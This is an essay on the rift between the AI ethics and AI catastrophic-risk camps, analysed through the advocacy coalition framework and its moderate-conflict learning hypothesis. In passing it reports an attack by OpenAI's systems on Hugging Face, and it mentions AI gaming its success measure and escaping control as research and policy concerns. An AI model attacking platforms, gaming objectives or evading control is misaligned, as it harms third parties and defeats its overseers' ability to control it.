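# Is the conflict between the AI ethics and catastrophic-risk camps too intense for them to learn from each other?

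## Who are the two camps, and what would it mean for them to learn from each other?

People who want governments and companies to restrain artificial intelligence (AI) fall roughly into two camps. Researchers and advocates in the AI ethics camp prioritize harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. The catastrophic-risk camp, often called "AI safety", prioritizes the risk that AI will cause mass death or human extinction, or escape human control.

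The two camps have argued for about a decade over which dangers deserve attention, money and legislation, and each has accused the other of bad faith. In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun a year of safety work at OpenAI, told an audience that he had until recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant almost the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". The mathematician Olle Häggström, who works mostly on the safety side, recounts this in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He thinks Aaronson's remark is an exaggeration, but wishes it were further from the truth.

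Learning from each other would mean that a person in one camp changes a belief, and keeps it changed, because of something a person in the other camp showed them. Political scientists who study long policy disputes expect such learning to be most likely when conflict is moderate, and unlikely when it is very low or very high.

### What each camp works on

The AI ethics camp focuses first on systems already in use. Its subjects, according to Häggström, include biased algorithms, intellectual property, privacy, the energy that AI models consume, and deepfakes and the threat they pose to democracy. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the camp's origins to critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, a field that examines how society and technology shape each other. Researchers in this tradition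 measure whether a model treats some groups of people worse than others, try to establish who should be held responsible for the harm, and press for explanations that the people affected can understand. Many of the remedies they favour lie outside the software, in regulation or in giving communities a part in design. Their two main conferences, on fairness, accountability and transparency (FAccT) and on AI, ethics and society (AIES), both date from 2018. Many of these researchers work in universities, and others work in independent bodies such as the Distributed AI Research Institute.

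The catastrophic-risk camp studies what more capable AI systems might do. Roytburg and Miller begin its history with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI more intelligent than people could destroy humanity unless its makers had worked out beforehand how to control it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, turned this worry into problems engineers could work on, such as how to stop a system from doing damage its instructions never mentioned or gaming its measure of success, and how people can supervise work that is too large or difficult for them to check. Effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources, has strongly influenced the field. The camp has no peer-reviewed conference entirely its own, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), and much of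 its research appears as preprints and blog posts. Its researchers typically work on the safety teams of AI companies or at non-profit organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test advanced models for dangerous abilities.

Both camps use the word "alignment" for making AI act in line with human values, but Roytburg and Miller observe that safety researchers treat it as a problem of control and ethics researchers as a problem of justice. Suppose software for sorting job applications keeps rejecting qualified women. A safety engineer would tend to look for a badly specified objective. An ethics researcher would ask what past hiring decisions went into the data, whose interests the objective served, and perhaps whether the employer should use the software at all.

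The two groups rarely write together. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of co-authorship links stayed within one field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and classed 95.4% of them as not engaging substantially with the other field. Neither figure covers campaigners and lobbyists, who seldom write research papers. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, and their definition of safety includes research on model robustness by people who may never think about extinction.

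### Why the labels mislead

Many of the people these labels are meant to describe reject them. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe the two stereotypes in order to argue against them. The stereotypical ethics researcher cares mainly about social harms, attributes them to social causes, dismisses talk of rapid AI progress as hype, and holds developers responsible for what they build. The stereotypical safety researcher cares mainly about extinction, considers it a technical problem, believes the talk of rapid progress, and thinks competition between firms and states partly dictates what developers do. The subject is sensitive enough that Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references and thanked none of their readers by name.

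They also criticize the usual names for the camps. "Ethics" is an odd name for only one side, since longtermism, the view that people in the far future deserve the same moral weight as people alive today, is also an ethical position. If "safety" refers only to extinction, it implies that a biased police algorithm is not a safety matter for the people it singles out. "Near-term" is a poor description of discrimination, which will be around for a long time, and "long-term" is a poor description of uncontrolled AI, which could do serious damage within a decade. Häggström would drop both terms, because by 2024 many forecasts for AI that rivals humans had shrunk from decades to single-digit years. The number of camps is also uncertain. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), alignment sometimes counts as a third camp and sometimes as part of either of the other two.

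Roytburg and Miller's own data give these objections some support. Of the 4,564 authors in their collection with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields. Keywords are a crude test of belief, but so much overlap would be very unlikely if the authors were split cleanly into two camps. Bristow and colleagues add that both sides doubt whether technology companies take their responsibilities seriously, fear design flaws that will be hard to undo later, and support many of the same regulations.

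The main remaining difference, according to Bristow and colleagues, is over how likely AI is to become uncontrollable. Safety researchers generally think that continued progress will eventually produce autonomous systems that nobody can control, whereas ethics researchers consider this impossible or negligibly likely in the foreseeable future. The camps also differ in their moral priorities. Safety researchers tend to focus on protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and ethics researchers on protecting those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Bristow and colleagues drew these generalisations from reading the debate, not from a survey, so individual members of either camp may not share these views.

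### Coalitions and their beliefs

The expectation about moderate conflict comes from the advocacy coalition framework, a theory of policymaking that Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith devised in the 1980s. Political scientists still apply and revise it, and *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*, a collection edited by Jenkins-Smith and Weible (2025), contains eleven case studies.

An advocacy coalition is a group of people who share basic beliefs about one field of policy and coordinate to put those beliefs into effect. Its members can include legislators, officials, scientists, journalists and campaigners. Weible and Ingold (2018), in *What are advocacy coalitions and why do they matter?*, explain that coalitions form and persist because people respond most strongly to threats to what they care about. It is open to dispute whether the two AI camps are rival coalitions. *The dynamics of AI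 policymaking in the US* instead divides the field between advocates of minimal regulation and advocates of stricter controls.

This theory sorts beliefs into three tiers, which Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation*. Deep core beliefs are fundamental values that apply in every field of policy. Policy core beliefs are a person's basic positions and priorities within one field. Secondary beliefs concern the means: which instrument to use, at what threshold, and based on which detailed facts. Secondary beliefs are the easiest to change. People will give one up before they admit a weakness in their policy core, according to Weible and Nohrstedt in *The advocacy coalition framework*. Paul Cairney, quoted in the glossary entry *deep core beliefs*, compares a change in the deep core to a religious conversion.

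### Two researchers and an audit rule

Imagine a state legislature drafting a law that would require every developer of the most advanced AI models to have an independent audit each year. Two researchers testify, a woman from the AI ethics camp and a man who studies extinction risk. Both want audits, but they disagree about what the auditors should look for and who should see the results.

Illinois and California have such laws. An act that Illinois passed in 2026 requires annual outside audits and makes developers publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. That September, California's governor signed laws that create a framework for organisations that verify AI systems and a state register of auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing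 framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Working groups in California have yet to settle the standards, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes little agreement on what the key risks are. Audits appeal to both camps. They suit the ethics camp's long interest in accountability, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers from METR and Apollo Research, calls for rigorous outside assessment of the leading companies' safety and security practices.

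The two researchers' disagreements sort into the tiers like this:

| Tier | The ethics researcher | The extinction-risk researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Deep core | Society owes most to the people who carry the heaviest burdens. | Everyone's interests count equally, including those of people not yet born. |
| Policy core | The gravest harms come from powerful institutions using AI on people with little power. | The gravest harm would come from AI that people can no longer control. |
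| Secondary | Auditors should examine systems in use, for instance in hiring and lending, and publish everything. | Auditors should test models before release, for instance for help with weapons, and keep hazardous results confidential. |

The likelihood of losing control of AI is hard to place in the table. It is a question of fact, and most questions of fact about an audit rule belong at the bottom. But Sabatier counted beliefs about causes across a whole field as part of the policy core, and a person's belief about losing control determines what they think AI regulation is chiefly for. Bristow and colleagues trace a series of other disputes to this belief, including how urgent the matter is, how much regulation would be proportionate, and whether people who warn of uncontrollable AI are acting in good faith. Evidence about it will therefore meet more resistance than evidence about, say,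 whether a particular test for discrimination gives consistent results. Either researcher could accept a correction about the test without giving up any important conviction.

Suspicion gets in the way of even small corrections. The devil shift is the tendency to see opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are. When the extinction-risk researcher asks for confidentiality, his colleague from the ethics camp concludes that he is shielding the companies. She becomes more certain when she reads in CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that one of those companies supports audits. When she asks for tests of hiring software, he concludes that she is trying to defeat the bill by overloading it with demands. Either of them could be right, and a suspicion is a devil shift only to the extent that it goes beyond the facts.

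A policy broker mainly wants to keep the conflict within bounds and reach a reasonable solution. The legislative committee's chief of staff is perhaps one example. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith thought brokers might learn before the coalitions do. Evidence that moves neither researcher may still persuade the chief of staff, and so change the bill. In studies of research networks, the word has a different meaning. Roytburg and Miller call authors who connect the two fields brokers, and found that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections. An author can connect the fields without wanting to settle their quarrel.

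### Learning or a deal

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith defined policy-oriented learning as "enduring alterations of thought or behavioral intentions that result from experience". Cross-coalition learning is a change of this kind that results from dealing with a rival coalition.

An extinction-risk researcher might start out believing that auditors can rely on test results the company gives them. An ethics researcher shows him how vendors of hiring software have picked the data that made their products look fair, and he decides that auditors must choose their own tests and see the underlying records. If he still insists on this two years later, in a hearing about a different bill in which she has no part, he has learned from her at the secondary tier, even though he fears extinction as much as ever. She might learn in turn that some test results are dangerous to publish, once he has taken her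 through one. Learning at the policy core would be a much larger change. She would come to see loss of control as a serious reason to regulate, or he would decide that the power of AI companies is as grave a danger as the machines. Weible and Nohrstedt cite a study of pharmacy policy in Denmark in which opponents did learn at this level, which surprised the theory's users.

Suppose instead that the session is nearly over and the bill is short of votes. The researchers agree that the bill will include her tests for discrimination and his tests for weapons, and that the weapons results will be confidential. Both testify in favour and it passes, but neither has come to believe anything new about AI since the spring. This is a tactical alliance, and Weible and Nohrstedt list negotiated agreement and learning as separate routes to policy change. They say the main spur to negotiation is a "hurting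 stalemate", in which both sides find the status quo unacceptable and have nowhere else to take their case.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas recommended something similar to the two AI camps in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do but disagree about why. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), which sets out the same proposal, gives research on how well auditing systems work as one project the camps could share. Such an agreement may do the public more good than changing minds would, but it is poor evidence that anyone has changed their mind.

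On the day of the vote, an onlooker could not tell whether the two researchers had learned from each other or only made a deal. The difference would show later, in whether they kept the borrowed idea once they no longer needed each other. Using the other camp's language is weak evidence of learning. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people may invoke the other community's concerns as cover while their methods and priorities stay the same.

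News can also change minds in both camps. The Transparency Coalition credits an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with alerting the world to the need for safeguards. If the ethics researcher read about the attack and began to worry about loss of control, she learned from the attack. We could call this cross-coalition learning only if we knew that the other camp's evidence or arguments had helped persuade her, and usually only she could tell us that.

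## How much conflict does the theory say is too much?

Political scientists have a hypothesis about how much conflict is too much, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold. According to Weible and Nohrstedt, rival coalitions are most likely to learn from each other at "an intermediate level of informed conflict". The coalitions must also "each have the technical resources to engage in such a debate", and their conflict must be "between secondary aspects of one belief system and core elements of the other" or "between important secondary aspects of the two belief systems". Under this hypothesis, learning is unlikely when both sides are defending their core beliefs.

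If the two researchers who testified about an audit rule argue over whether auditors can rely on a company's own test results, each is defending a secondary belief, and either can concede without giving up a core one. Suppose she then proposes that auditors spend most of their hours on hiring software. She sees this as a question of how to divide up the work, but he thinks it defeats the purpose of the law. Under the hypothesis, learning is still possible here, because the issue is secondary for her and she can give way. Neither can give way when they argue about whether AI will escape human control, because that is a core matter for both.

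The requirement about technical resources explains the word "informed", since each side needs people who can follow the other's evidence and answer it with their own. Without such people, a coalition can only take its rival's findings on trust or reject them. Weible (2008), in *Expert-Based Information and Policy Subsystems*, expects that when only one coalition has experts, people will start to argue about how far experts should decide such matters.

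The idea is almost as old as the framework. Sabatier argued in 1987 that during intense conflicts people learn from their own side and use expert findings against the other side. Weible and Nohrstedt trace the role of conflict levels to a 1990 book by Jenkins-Smith. In a 1999 version, which Weible quotes, Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith wrote only that learning is "more likely" at an intermediate level of conflict. Both wordings are comparative, and neither gives a level of conflict at which learning becomes impossible.

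### Why learning should peak in the middle

When conflict is low, rivals focus on more pressing things. If the audit bill covered only software that schedules hospital appointments, the extinction-risk researcher would probably skip the ethics researcher's testimony to prepare for other hearings, even though he might well have agreed with it.

When conflict is high, people read every word of the other side's work looking for mistakes. Weible and Nohrstedt expect them to put their effort into defending their own claims and refuting their opponents'. A concession would give the other side something to quote and might make their allies trust them less. The devil shift also makes them doubt their opponents' motives as well as their data. Weible expects experts to become leading allies of one coalition and leading opponents of the other, so that even a careful finding looks partisan to the other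 coalition.

Between these extremes, the rival's proposal is threatening enough that people have to examine it, but not so threatening that they refuse to change their minds. Her plan might take up a third of the auditors' time, so he has to find out whether her tests are any good. If they are, he can admit it and still get most of what he wanted.

Weible and Nohrstedt describe the relationship as an inverted quadratic, which on a graph is an upside-down U. A toy version shows where the shape comes from. Let C be the level of conflict, from 0 for none to 1 for the worst imaginable. Suppose that the attention rivals pay each other rises in step with conflict, so that it equals C, and that their openness to persuasion falls in step with it, so that it equals 1 − C. Learning needs both, so multiply them:

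L = C × (1 − C) = C − C²

L peaks at 0.25 when C = 0.5. It falls to 0.09 both at C = 0.1, where the rivals are open-minded but hardly listen, and at C = 0.9, where they listen closely but concede almost nothing.

The peak falls halfway only because attention rises as fast as openness falls. If openness held up for longer and then dropped quickly, as 1 − C² does, the peak would move to about 0.58, and learning at C = 0.9 would nearly double, to 0.17. For any curve of the form L = bC − cC², the peak is at b/(2c), where b is how fast conflict attracts attention and c is how fast it hardens positions. Weible and Nohrstedt give no values for b or c. There is also no published threshold for where "moderate" conflict begins or ends, so nobody can look up whether a given quarrel is still moderate.

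Weible offers a rougher guide, describing three ideal types of policy subsystem and how much learning to expect in each. A policy subsystem is the people and institutions that deal with one policy problem in one place.

| | Unitary | Collaborative | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalitions | One dominates, and any opponents are disorganised | Rivals disagree but cooperate | Rivals compete and distrust each other |
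| Conflict | Little | Intermediate | High |
| Scientific uncertainty | The dominant side exploits it | Both sides admit it and adjust as they go | Both sides exploit it |
| Learning between rivals | None | High | Low |

The bottom row only roughly follows an upside-down U, because a unitary subsystem has no organised rival and so no learning between rivals, whereas an adversarial one still has some. Weible says that a collaborative subsystem may turn adversarial when newcomers arrive from a competing field or some event upsets the balance of power, and that it becomes collaborative again through a hurting stalemate, the same condition that pushes rivals to negotiate.

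### What the tests have found

A good test would compare disputes at three or more levels of conflict, follow the same people over time and trace each change of mind to its source. With only two levels, a researcher cannot tell an upside-down U from a straight line. Most of the evidence covers moderate to high conflict, and it gives some support to the idea that high conflict hinders learning. There is very little evidence on whether people also learn little when conflict is low.

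In *Coalitions, Science, and Belief Change*, Weible and Sabatier (2009) compared questionnaires from people involved in water-quality policy at Lake Tahoe, on the border between California and Nevada. The first set was from 1984, when the dispute was adversarial, and the second from 2001, when it had become collaborative. The rival coalitions had moved closer together on some of their beliefs. But participants were no more likely in the collaborative period to base their proposals on scientific findings, so if the rivals did learn, it is unclear whether they learned from science. Weaver (2011), in reading notes on the article, quotes its further caution that beliefs may have changed because the participants did. Over seventeen years, people with different views could have replaced the original participants without anyone changing their mind.

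The Danish pharmacy study surprised the framework's users. Larsen, Vrangbæk and Traulsen (2006), in *Advocacy coalitions and pharmacy policy in Denmark*, used documents and interviews to follow a dispute over deregulating the distribution of medicines between 1996 and 2001. One coalition wanted the state to control pharmacies and the other wanted full liberalisation. Over those five years, the people involved generally turned against a market reform they had at first favoured, which meant that their policy core beliefs had changed. Larsen and colleagues say this happened because technical matters began to influence people as the discussion became more specific, and because established norms led politicians to take pharmacists' concerns into account. The hypothesis would lead one to expect technical detail to have an influence, but not on policy core beliefs. A single dispute also cannot show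 whether more or less conflict would have produced a different result.

Two studies of oil and gas drilling in Colorado look at a much angrier dispute. In *Understanding a Period of Policy Change*, Heikkila, Pierce and colleagues (2014) examined how the state came to regulate the disclosure of chemicals used in hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, which releases oil and gas by forcing fluid into rock. They coded the documents that organisations published during the rulemaking. Industry and environmental groups were far apart on fracking itself and on whom they cast as heroes, victims and villains, but their beliefs partly converged on disclosing chemicals. This gives some support to the requirement that the dispute touch secondary beliefs, and it suggests that rivals who are far apart on a larger issue can still find a narrower disagreement they can manage. However, the interviews pointed to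 a negotiated agreement as well as learning, and it is hard to tell from published documents what an organisation has come to believe and what it has agreed to say.

In the later study, *When does science persuade (or not persuade) in high‐conflict policy contexts?*, Heikkila, Weible and Gerlak (2020) used surveys from 2015 and 2017 to examine how scientific information affected the positions of people active in the Colorado dispute. Respondents were most likely to keep their position or hold it more firmly after encountering science. Whether they changed position depended partly on how contentious they thought the issue was, and also on how they perceived the risks, their networks and their experience with science. The surveys are good evidence of how people treat science in a fierce dispute, but weaker evidence for the curve, because the study had no calm dispute for comparison and because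 science can reach people from their own side as easily as from their rivals.

Colorado also has a calmer case. After a severe drought in 2002, the state set up roundtables where farmers, cities, environmentalists and others could plan its water use together. *Linking Policy-Oriented Learning to Policy Change in Collaborative Environmental Governance Processes* (Koebele, 2017) draws on 40 interviews and a survey of 111 participants. Certain features of the process and a person's own liking for collaboration both predicted how much that person learned. Participants who had learned more also thought the roundtables had changed policy more. Everyone in the study took part in a collaborative process, so the study can explain why some people learned more than others but not what would have happened in a bitter process.

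Few of these studies show who learned from whom. Gronow, Satoh and Ylä-Anttila, in *The conditions for policy-oriented learning*, designed a study of Finnish climate policy to fill this gap. They argue that earlier research mixed up learning from allies with learning from opponents, so they study pairs of organisations and separate pairs within one coalition from pairs that span two. With two rounds of data on the same organisations, they can see whether the beliefs of each pair have moved closer together or further apart. The main factor they test is the reputation of whoever supplies the scientific information, rather than the level of conflict, so the design is better suited to finding out who persuades whom than how much conflict is too much.

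Policy & Politics' *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy* (2026) describes a subsystem that passed through all three of Weible's types between 2000 and 2021. The case concerns how Germany dealt with some 1.6 million tonnes of munitions dumped at sea after the war. The subsystem was unitary at first, when one coalition dominated and the authorities removed munitions only if there was immediate danger. It became adversarial when competing coalitions formed, then collaborative when they began to work together, and the collaborative phase made policy change possible. The sequence is only suggestive, because policy can change without learning. The calm early years also don't show that low conflict prevents rivals from learning, because the dominant coalition had no real rival.

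Reviewers of the wider literature have not settled how much conflict is too much. *Themes and Variations* (Weible, Sabatier and McQueen, 2009) reviewed 80 applications of the framework from nearly 20 years. It found that the framework's hypotheses tended to hold up, but when coalitions learn from each other was among the questions that remained open. Weible and Nohrstedt, drawing on that review, report that researchers had tested the hypothesis about conflict more than most of the others about learning, with mixed results. A shortage of studies doesn't explain the mixed results, since *There and Back Again* (Pierce, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) counted another 161 applications between 2007 and 2014. Yet Gerlak, Heikkila and Weible, in *Learning About Learning in Contested Policy Contexts*, say that work on learning within the framework "has stagnated". The 2025 review by Wesche and colleagues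 narrowed over 700 articles to 45, but it covers how allies coordinate, not how opponents learn.

Weible co-wrote the Tahoe study, the two fracking studies and the 2009 review, so much of the doubt about the hypothesis comes from people who helped develop the framework. They had no obvious reason to exaggerate that doubt.

### Weaknesses in the hypothesis

Jenkins-Smith and Sabatier, who founded the framework, present it in *Evaluating the Advocacy Coalition Framework* as a causal theory of how policy is made. If they are right, moderate conflict should help produce learning. But it is just as plausible that learning moderates conflict. Once the two audit researchers have each accepted a point from the other, they have less to fight about. A survey the following year would find moderate conflict alongside learning whichever came first.

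Part of the link between conflict and learning comes from how researchers measure conflict. When the Tahoe coalitions' beliefs converged, Weible and Sabatier took this as a sign that conflict had eased to a more intermediate level. Weible and Heikkila's survey index of conflict intensity, in *Connecting Cognitive and Behavioral Characteristics of Policy Conflict*, also includes disagreement. If researchers measure conflict partly by how far apart people's beliefs are, any learning that brings rivals' beliefs closer automatically lowers the conflict score. To avoid this, they would have to measure conflict first and learning later, in the same people.

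A third factor could also produce both the calm and the learning. Koebele found that people who like collaborating learn more, and such people presumably also keep arguments civil. A calm dispute may then contain more learning because of who joined it, in which case calming another dispute would do less good than the hypothesis suggests. Past conflict may matter too. *Emotion and the Advocacy Coalition Framework* (2026) argues that emotional attachments often draw people into coalitions before their beliefs line up, or regardless of whether they do, and that durable attachments can keep affecting what people learn. If so, two coalitions that disagree only moderately today might still learn as little as they did when they were fighting hard. A curve that relates learning only to the current level of conflict would not account for this.

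Another weakness is that researchers can decide what counts as "moderate" after they know the result. If rivals learn from each other in a dispute that looked bitter, a defender of the hypothesis can say that the conflict was really moderate, and if they fail to learn in a mild one, that it was too mild. Weible's three types make this easier, since he identifies intermediate conflict with a subsystem in which the coalitions already cooperate, trust each other to some degree and meet in forums that work by consensus. It is not very surprising that such coalitions learn from each other, and the moderate level of conflict may have had nothing to do with it.

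Researchers have still more freedom in choosing what to measure. The Colorado rivals were in high conflict over fracking but in milder conflict over the disclosure of chemicals. Their partial convergence would count against the hypothesis if a researcher rated the whole dispute, but in its favour if the researcher rated only the disclosure rule. A fair test has to fix the issues and periods, and rank them by level of conflict, before anyone looks for learning. Even without an agreed threshold, such a ranking could prove the hypothesis wrong, for example if learning were most common in the fiercest disputes.

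Learning is hard to observe, and a new policy is a poor guide to whether it has happened. Plümer, in *When does policy learning lead to policy change?*, quotes a 1992 warning by Colin Bennett and Michael Howlett that we may know of learning only because policy has changed. Plümer distinguishes between changes in what people believe, in the policy they prefer, and in the policy the government adopts. A legislator might come to believe that hiring software discriminates and still prefer not to regulate it, or might prefer a new rule and lack the votes. Plümer also cites a study of food aid in Italian municipalities during the COVID-19 pandemic that identified four possible outcomes: learning with policy change, learning without it, policy change without learning, and neither. Researchers who looked only at laws would miss some learning and credit rivals with some that never happened.

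Researchers also define "learning" differently. Plümer mentions a review that found more than 60 types of policy learning. In *Theories on policy learning*, Moyson and Scholten (2018) use the term for strengthening a belief as well as for revising one. By that definition, the Coloradans who became surer of their position after reading the science had learned, and even the fiercest disputes might produce a lot of learning. The hypothesis about moderate conflict makes sense only if learning from a rival means accepting some of what the rival says, so a study that counts hardened opinions as learning cannot test it.

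### Other reasons why rivals may not learn

Rivals may fail to learn from each other for reasons other than conflict, and Weible and Nohrstedt list several other conditions that affect learning. Rivals should learn more when they meet in a forum where professional norms prevail and which is prestigious enough to make professionals from both sides attend. They should learn more when a problem comes with accepted numbers and theory than when the evidence is mostly qualitative or subjective. They should also learn more about natural systems than about social ones, because people in social systems can change their behaviour to suit their interests, and controlled experiments on social systems are harder to run. Koebele, however, cites research suggesting that scientific certainty can hinder learning in collaborative settings, since it leaves people less to deliberate about. Under most of these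 conditions, the two AI camps would struggle to learn from each other even if they were on good terms. They seldom share a forum, they have no agreed way to quantify the risk of extinction, and the companies they study can adapt to whatever a regulator decides to measure.

People also have personal reasons for not learning. Moyson and Scholten point out that people dislike admitting they were wrong, and that they consider their own well-being and their organisation's prosperity when updating their beliefs. An auditor whose firm sells discrimination tests has a reason to doubt that other tests matter more, even in a friendly discussion. Scholars also disagree about whether differences of opinion hinder learning. According to Moyson and Scholten, some theories of deliberation imply that large networks with diverse opinions create better conditions for learning, while other theorists expect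 divergent beliefs to reduce trust and make people overestimate the threat they pose to each other.

If the two AI camps are in bitter conflict and have learned little from each other, that fits the hypothesis, but it would fit the rival explanations equally well, since the obstacle could be the lack of a shared forum or the state of the evidence. Comparing different periods or topics within the quarrel is more informative. The forums and the kinds of evidence probably change more slowly than the intensity of the conflict, so if the camps learned more from each other in calmer years, or on topics that divided them less, conflict would become a more likely explanation.

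## Are the camps rival coalitions or two wings of one?

The hypothesis about moderate conflict concerns learning between rival coalitions. If the two AI camps belong to the same coalition, or are not coalitions at all, it does not apply to learning between them.

Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) give two criteria for a coalition: shared policy core beliefs and coordination. In the classic case, which Weible and Henry describe in *Advocacy Coalitions*, the coordination lasts a long time.

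### Applying the two criteria

The AI ethics camp meets both criteria most clearly in Brussels. In November 2021, 115 organisations issued a joint statement asking the European Union to put fundamental rights first in its draft AI Act. Ten groups, including European Digital Rights and AlgorithmWatch, wrote it together, according to epicenter.works' *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021). ECNL's *150 human rights organisations call on EU institutions to protect people’s rights* (2023) describes a similar appeal that 150 organisations made when the final negotiations began in July 2023. These groups agreed on what the law was for and kept working on it together for well over a year. They are campaigners, however, so their record is weak evidence about the university researchers who make up much of the camp.

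The catastrophic-risk camp is harder to classify. Its members agree that losing control of AI is the gravest danger, but they have disagreed about what to do. Häggström recalls that safety researchers hardly dared to suggest slowing AI down until about 2022, for fear of looking like Luddites. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of their most advanced systems for at least six months. That May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a different statement, on the risk of extinction, and their labs continued to develop AI. Whether to pause is a basic position on the field, so it belongs to the policy core. If the heads of the labs count as members, the camp agrees on the danger but doesn't share a full policy core. Signing a letter also involves very little coordination.

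Whether the two camps form one coalition depends on which policy core belief one considers. Both want governments to restrain AI companies, which puts them on the same side of the usual argument over markets and the state, but they disagree about which problem the restraint should solve. The camps have sometimes backed the same bills, but their coordination is weak. Roytburg and Miller found that most research collaborations stay within one camp.

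### What coalition studies of AI policy have found

Most studies of AI policy do not separate the two camps. *The dynamics of AI policymaking in the US*, which covers the Biden administration, identifies two coalitions, "innovation regulationists", who wanted minimal regulation, and "ethical regulationists", who wanted stricter controls. It finds that the innovation regulationists largely got what they wanted. Both AI camps would presumably count as ethical regulationists, but a study that sorts people by how much regulation they want will group the camps together whatever they think of each other. *Looking through a policy window*, a study of the US federal agenda, similarly contrasts social and ethical goals with economic and geopolitical ones.

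In *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Lake (2026) looked for coalitions in 326 position papers that companies, campaigners, universities and public bodies sent to the European Commission in 2020. Lake wrote rules that assigned sentences with certain wording to themes such as fundamental rights, transparency or competitiveness. A clustering algorithm then grouped papers with similar emphases into six clusters. The largest was about technical governance, such as standards and certification. Four others were about rights, innovation, the burden on industry, and safety in medicine and other regulated sectors, and the sixth was mixed.

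The ethics camp is easy to recognise in the rights cluster, where campaign groups and other non-profits wrote about 43.5% of the papers. The catastrophic-risk camp does not appear, but Lake's method was very unlikely to find it. None of the themes Lake describes is about catastrophe or loss of control, and sentences that matched no theme were discarded. Even the "safety" cluster is mostly about patients and clinical validation. Lake also cautions that people in the same cluster wrote similar things but did not necessarily work together, so the clusters are evidence for only one of the two criteria.

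*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 US states and followed debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. It argues that legislators of both parties could cooperate in those years partly because AI had no settled coalitions and no obvious place in existing party disputes. Cooperation became harder as lobbyists organised, as AI became attached to issues the parties already fought over, and as legislators moved from mild measures to tougher ones. The survey already showed a gap on policing, with 51% of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans thinking the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits.

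This divide is between parties, not between the AI camps. The laws concerned facial recognition, hiring, insurance and software that assesses defendants before trial, all subjects that the ethics camp works on, so the study offers almost no evidence about how the two camps relate. It does show that groups can share a position without being one coalition in any useful sense. In Idaho, the head of a trade association for bail insurers, whose business the pretrial software threatened, helped draft the law regulating it. Testimony from the American Civil Liberties Union about an earlier algorithm, used in the state's Medicaid decisions, helped persuade doubtful legislators.

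Only Fenner's research separates the two camps. In *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, Fenner (2026) reconstructs the arguments of two organisations that were very active on the AI Act. She finds a "fundamental cleavage" between established digital-rights groups and newer, US-based groups that focus on existential and systemic risks. Because campaigners have little room to influence EU policy, she expects one view of risk to prevail over the other. This is the best evidence that the camps are rivals. However, it rests on two organisations chosen to illustrate the split, and it covers their arguments, not their coordination.

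In an earlier version of the paper, based on policy and campaign documents, Fenner attributes the groups' different emphases to institutional, organisational and financial factors. If so, a group's message may reflect its funding and history as well as its beliefs. The advocacy coalition framework, which puts beliefs first, would then explain less of the split.

AI policy may also be too young to have settled coalitions. In *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025) studied three new issues in Switzerland: fracking, food waste and antibiotic resistance. They asked organisations about their priorities, their preferred policies and whom they worked with. Organisations with the same priorities often wanted different policies, and many worked closely with organisations whose priorities differed. On food waste, members of the smaller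 of the two groups had 17% of the possible working ties with each other but 25% of the possible ties with the other group.

Ingold and colleagues recognise a new field by three signs: the issue has only recently reached the agenda, no policy deals with it yet, and nobody is sure which level of government is responsible. AI no longer shows all three, since the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and several US states have laws. But responsibility is still in dispute in the US. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for one national standard instead of "fifty discordant ones". The Swiss results are therefore a reason not to assume that everyone in AI policy already belongs to a coalition.

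### A common opponent

Häggström thinks the two camps should see themselves as allies against the accelerationists. Accelerationists, such as the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, fear that excessive caution and regulation will slow or halt the benefits of AI. Häggström argues in his 2026 chapter, the published version of his essay, that the conflict between ethics and safety rests mostly on misunderstandings and that joining forces would make much more sense.

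Häggström considers all three ways of pairing two of the groups (AI ethics, AI safety and accelerationism) against the third, and people have suggested each. A public debate in June 2023 paired ethics with accelerationism. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an AI ethicist, argued against the safety advocates Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark over whether AI threatens human existence. Häggström prefers to pair ethics with safety, because both want developers to take risks seriously and proceed cautiously. Émile Torres, a critic of the safety camp, pairs safety with accelerationism.

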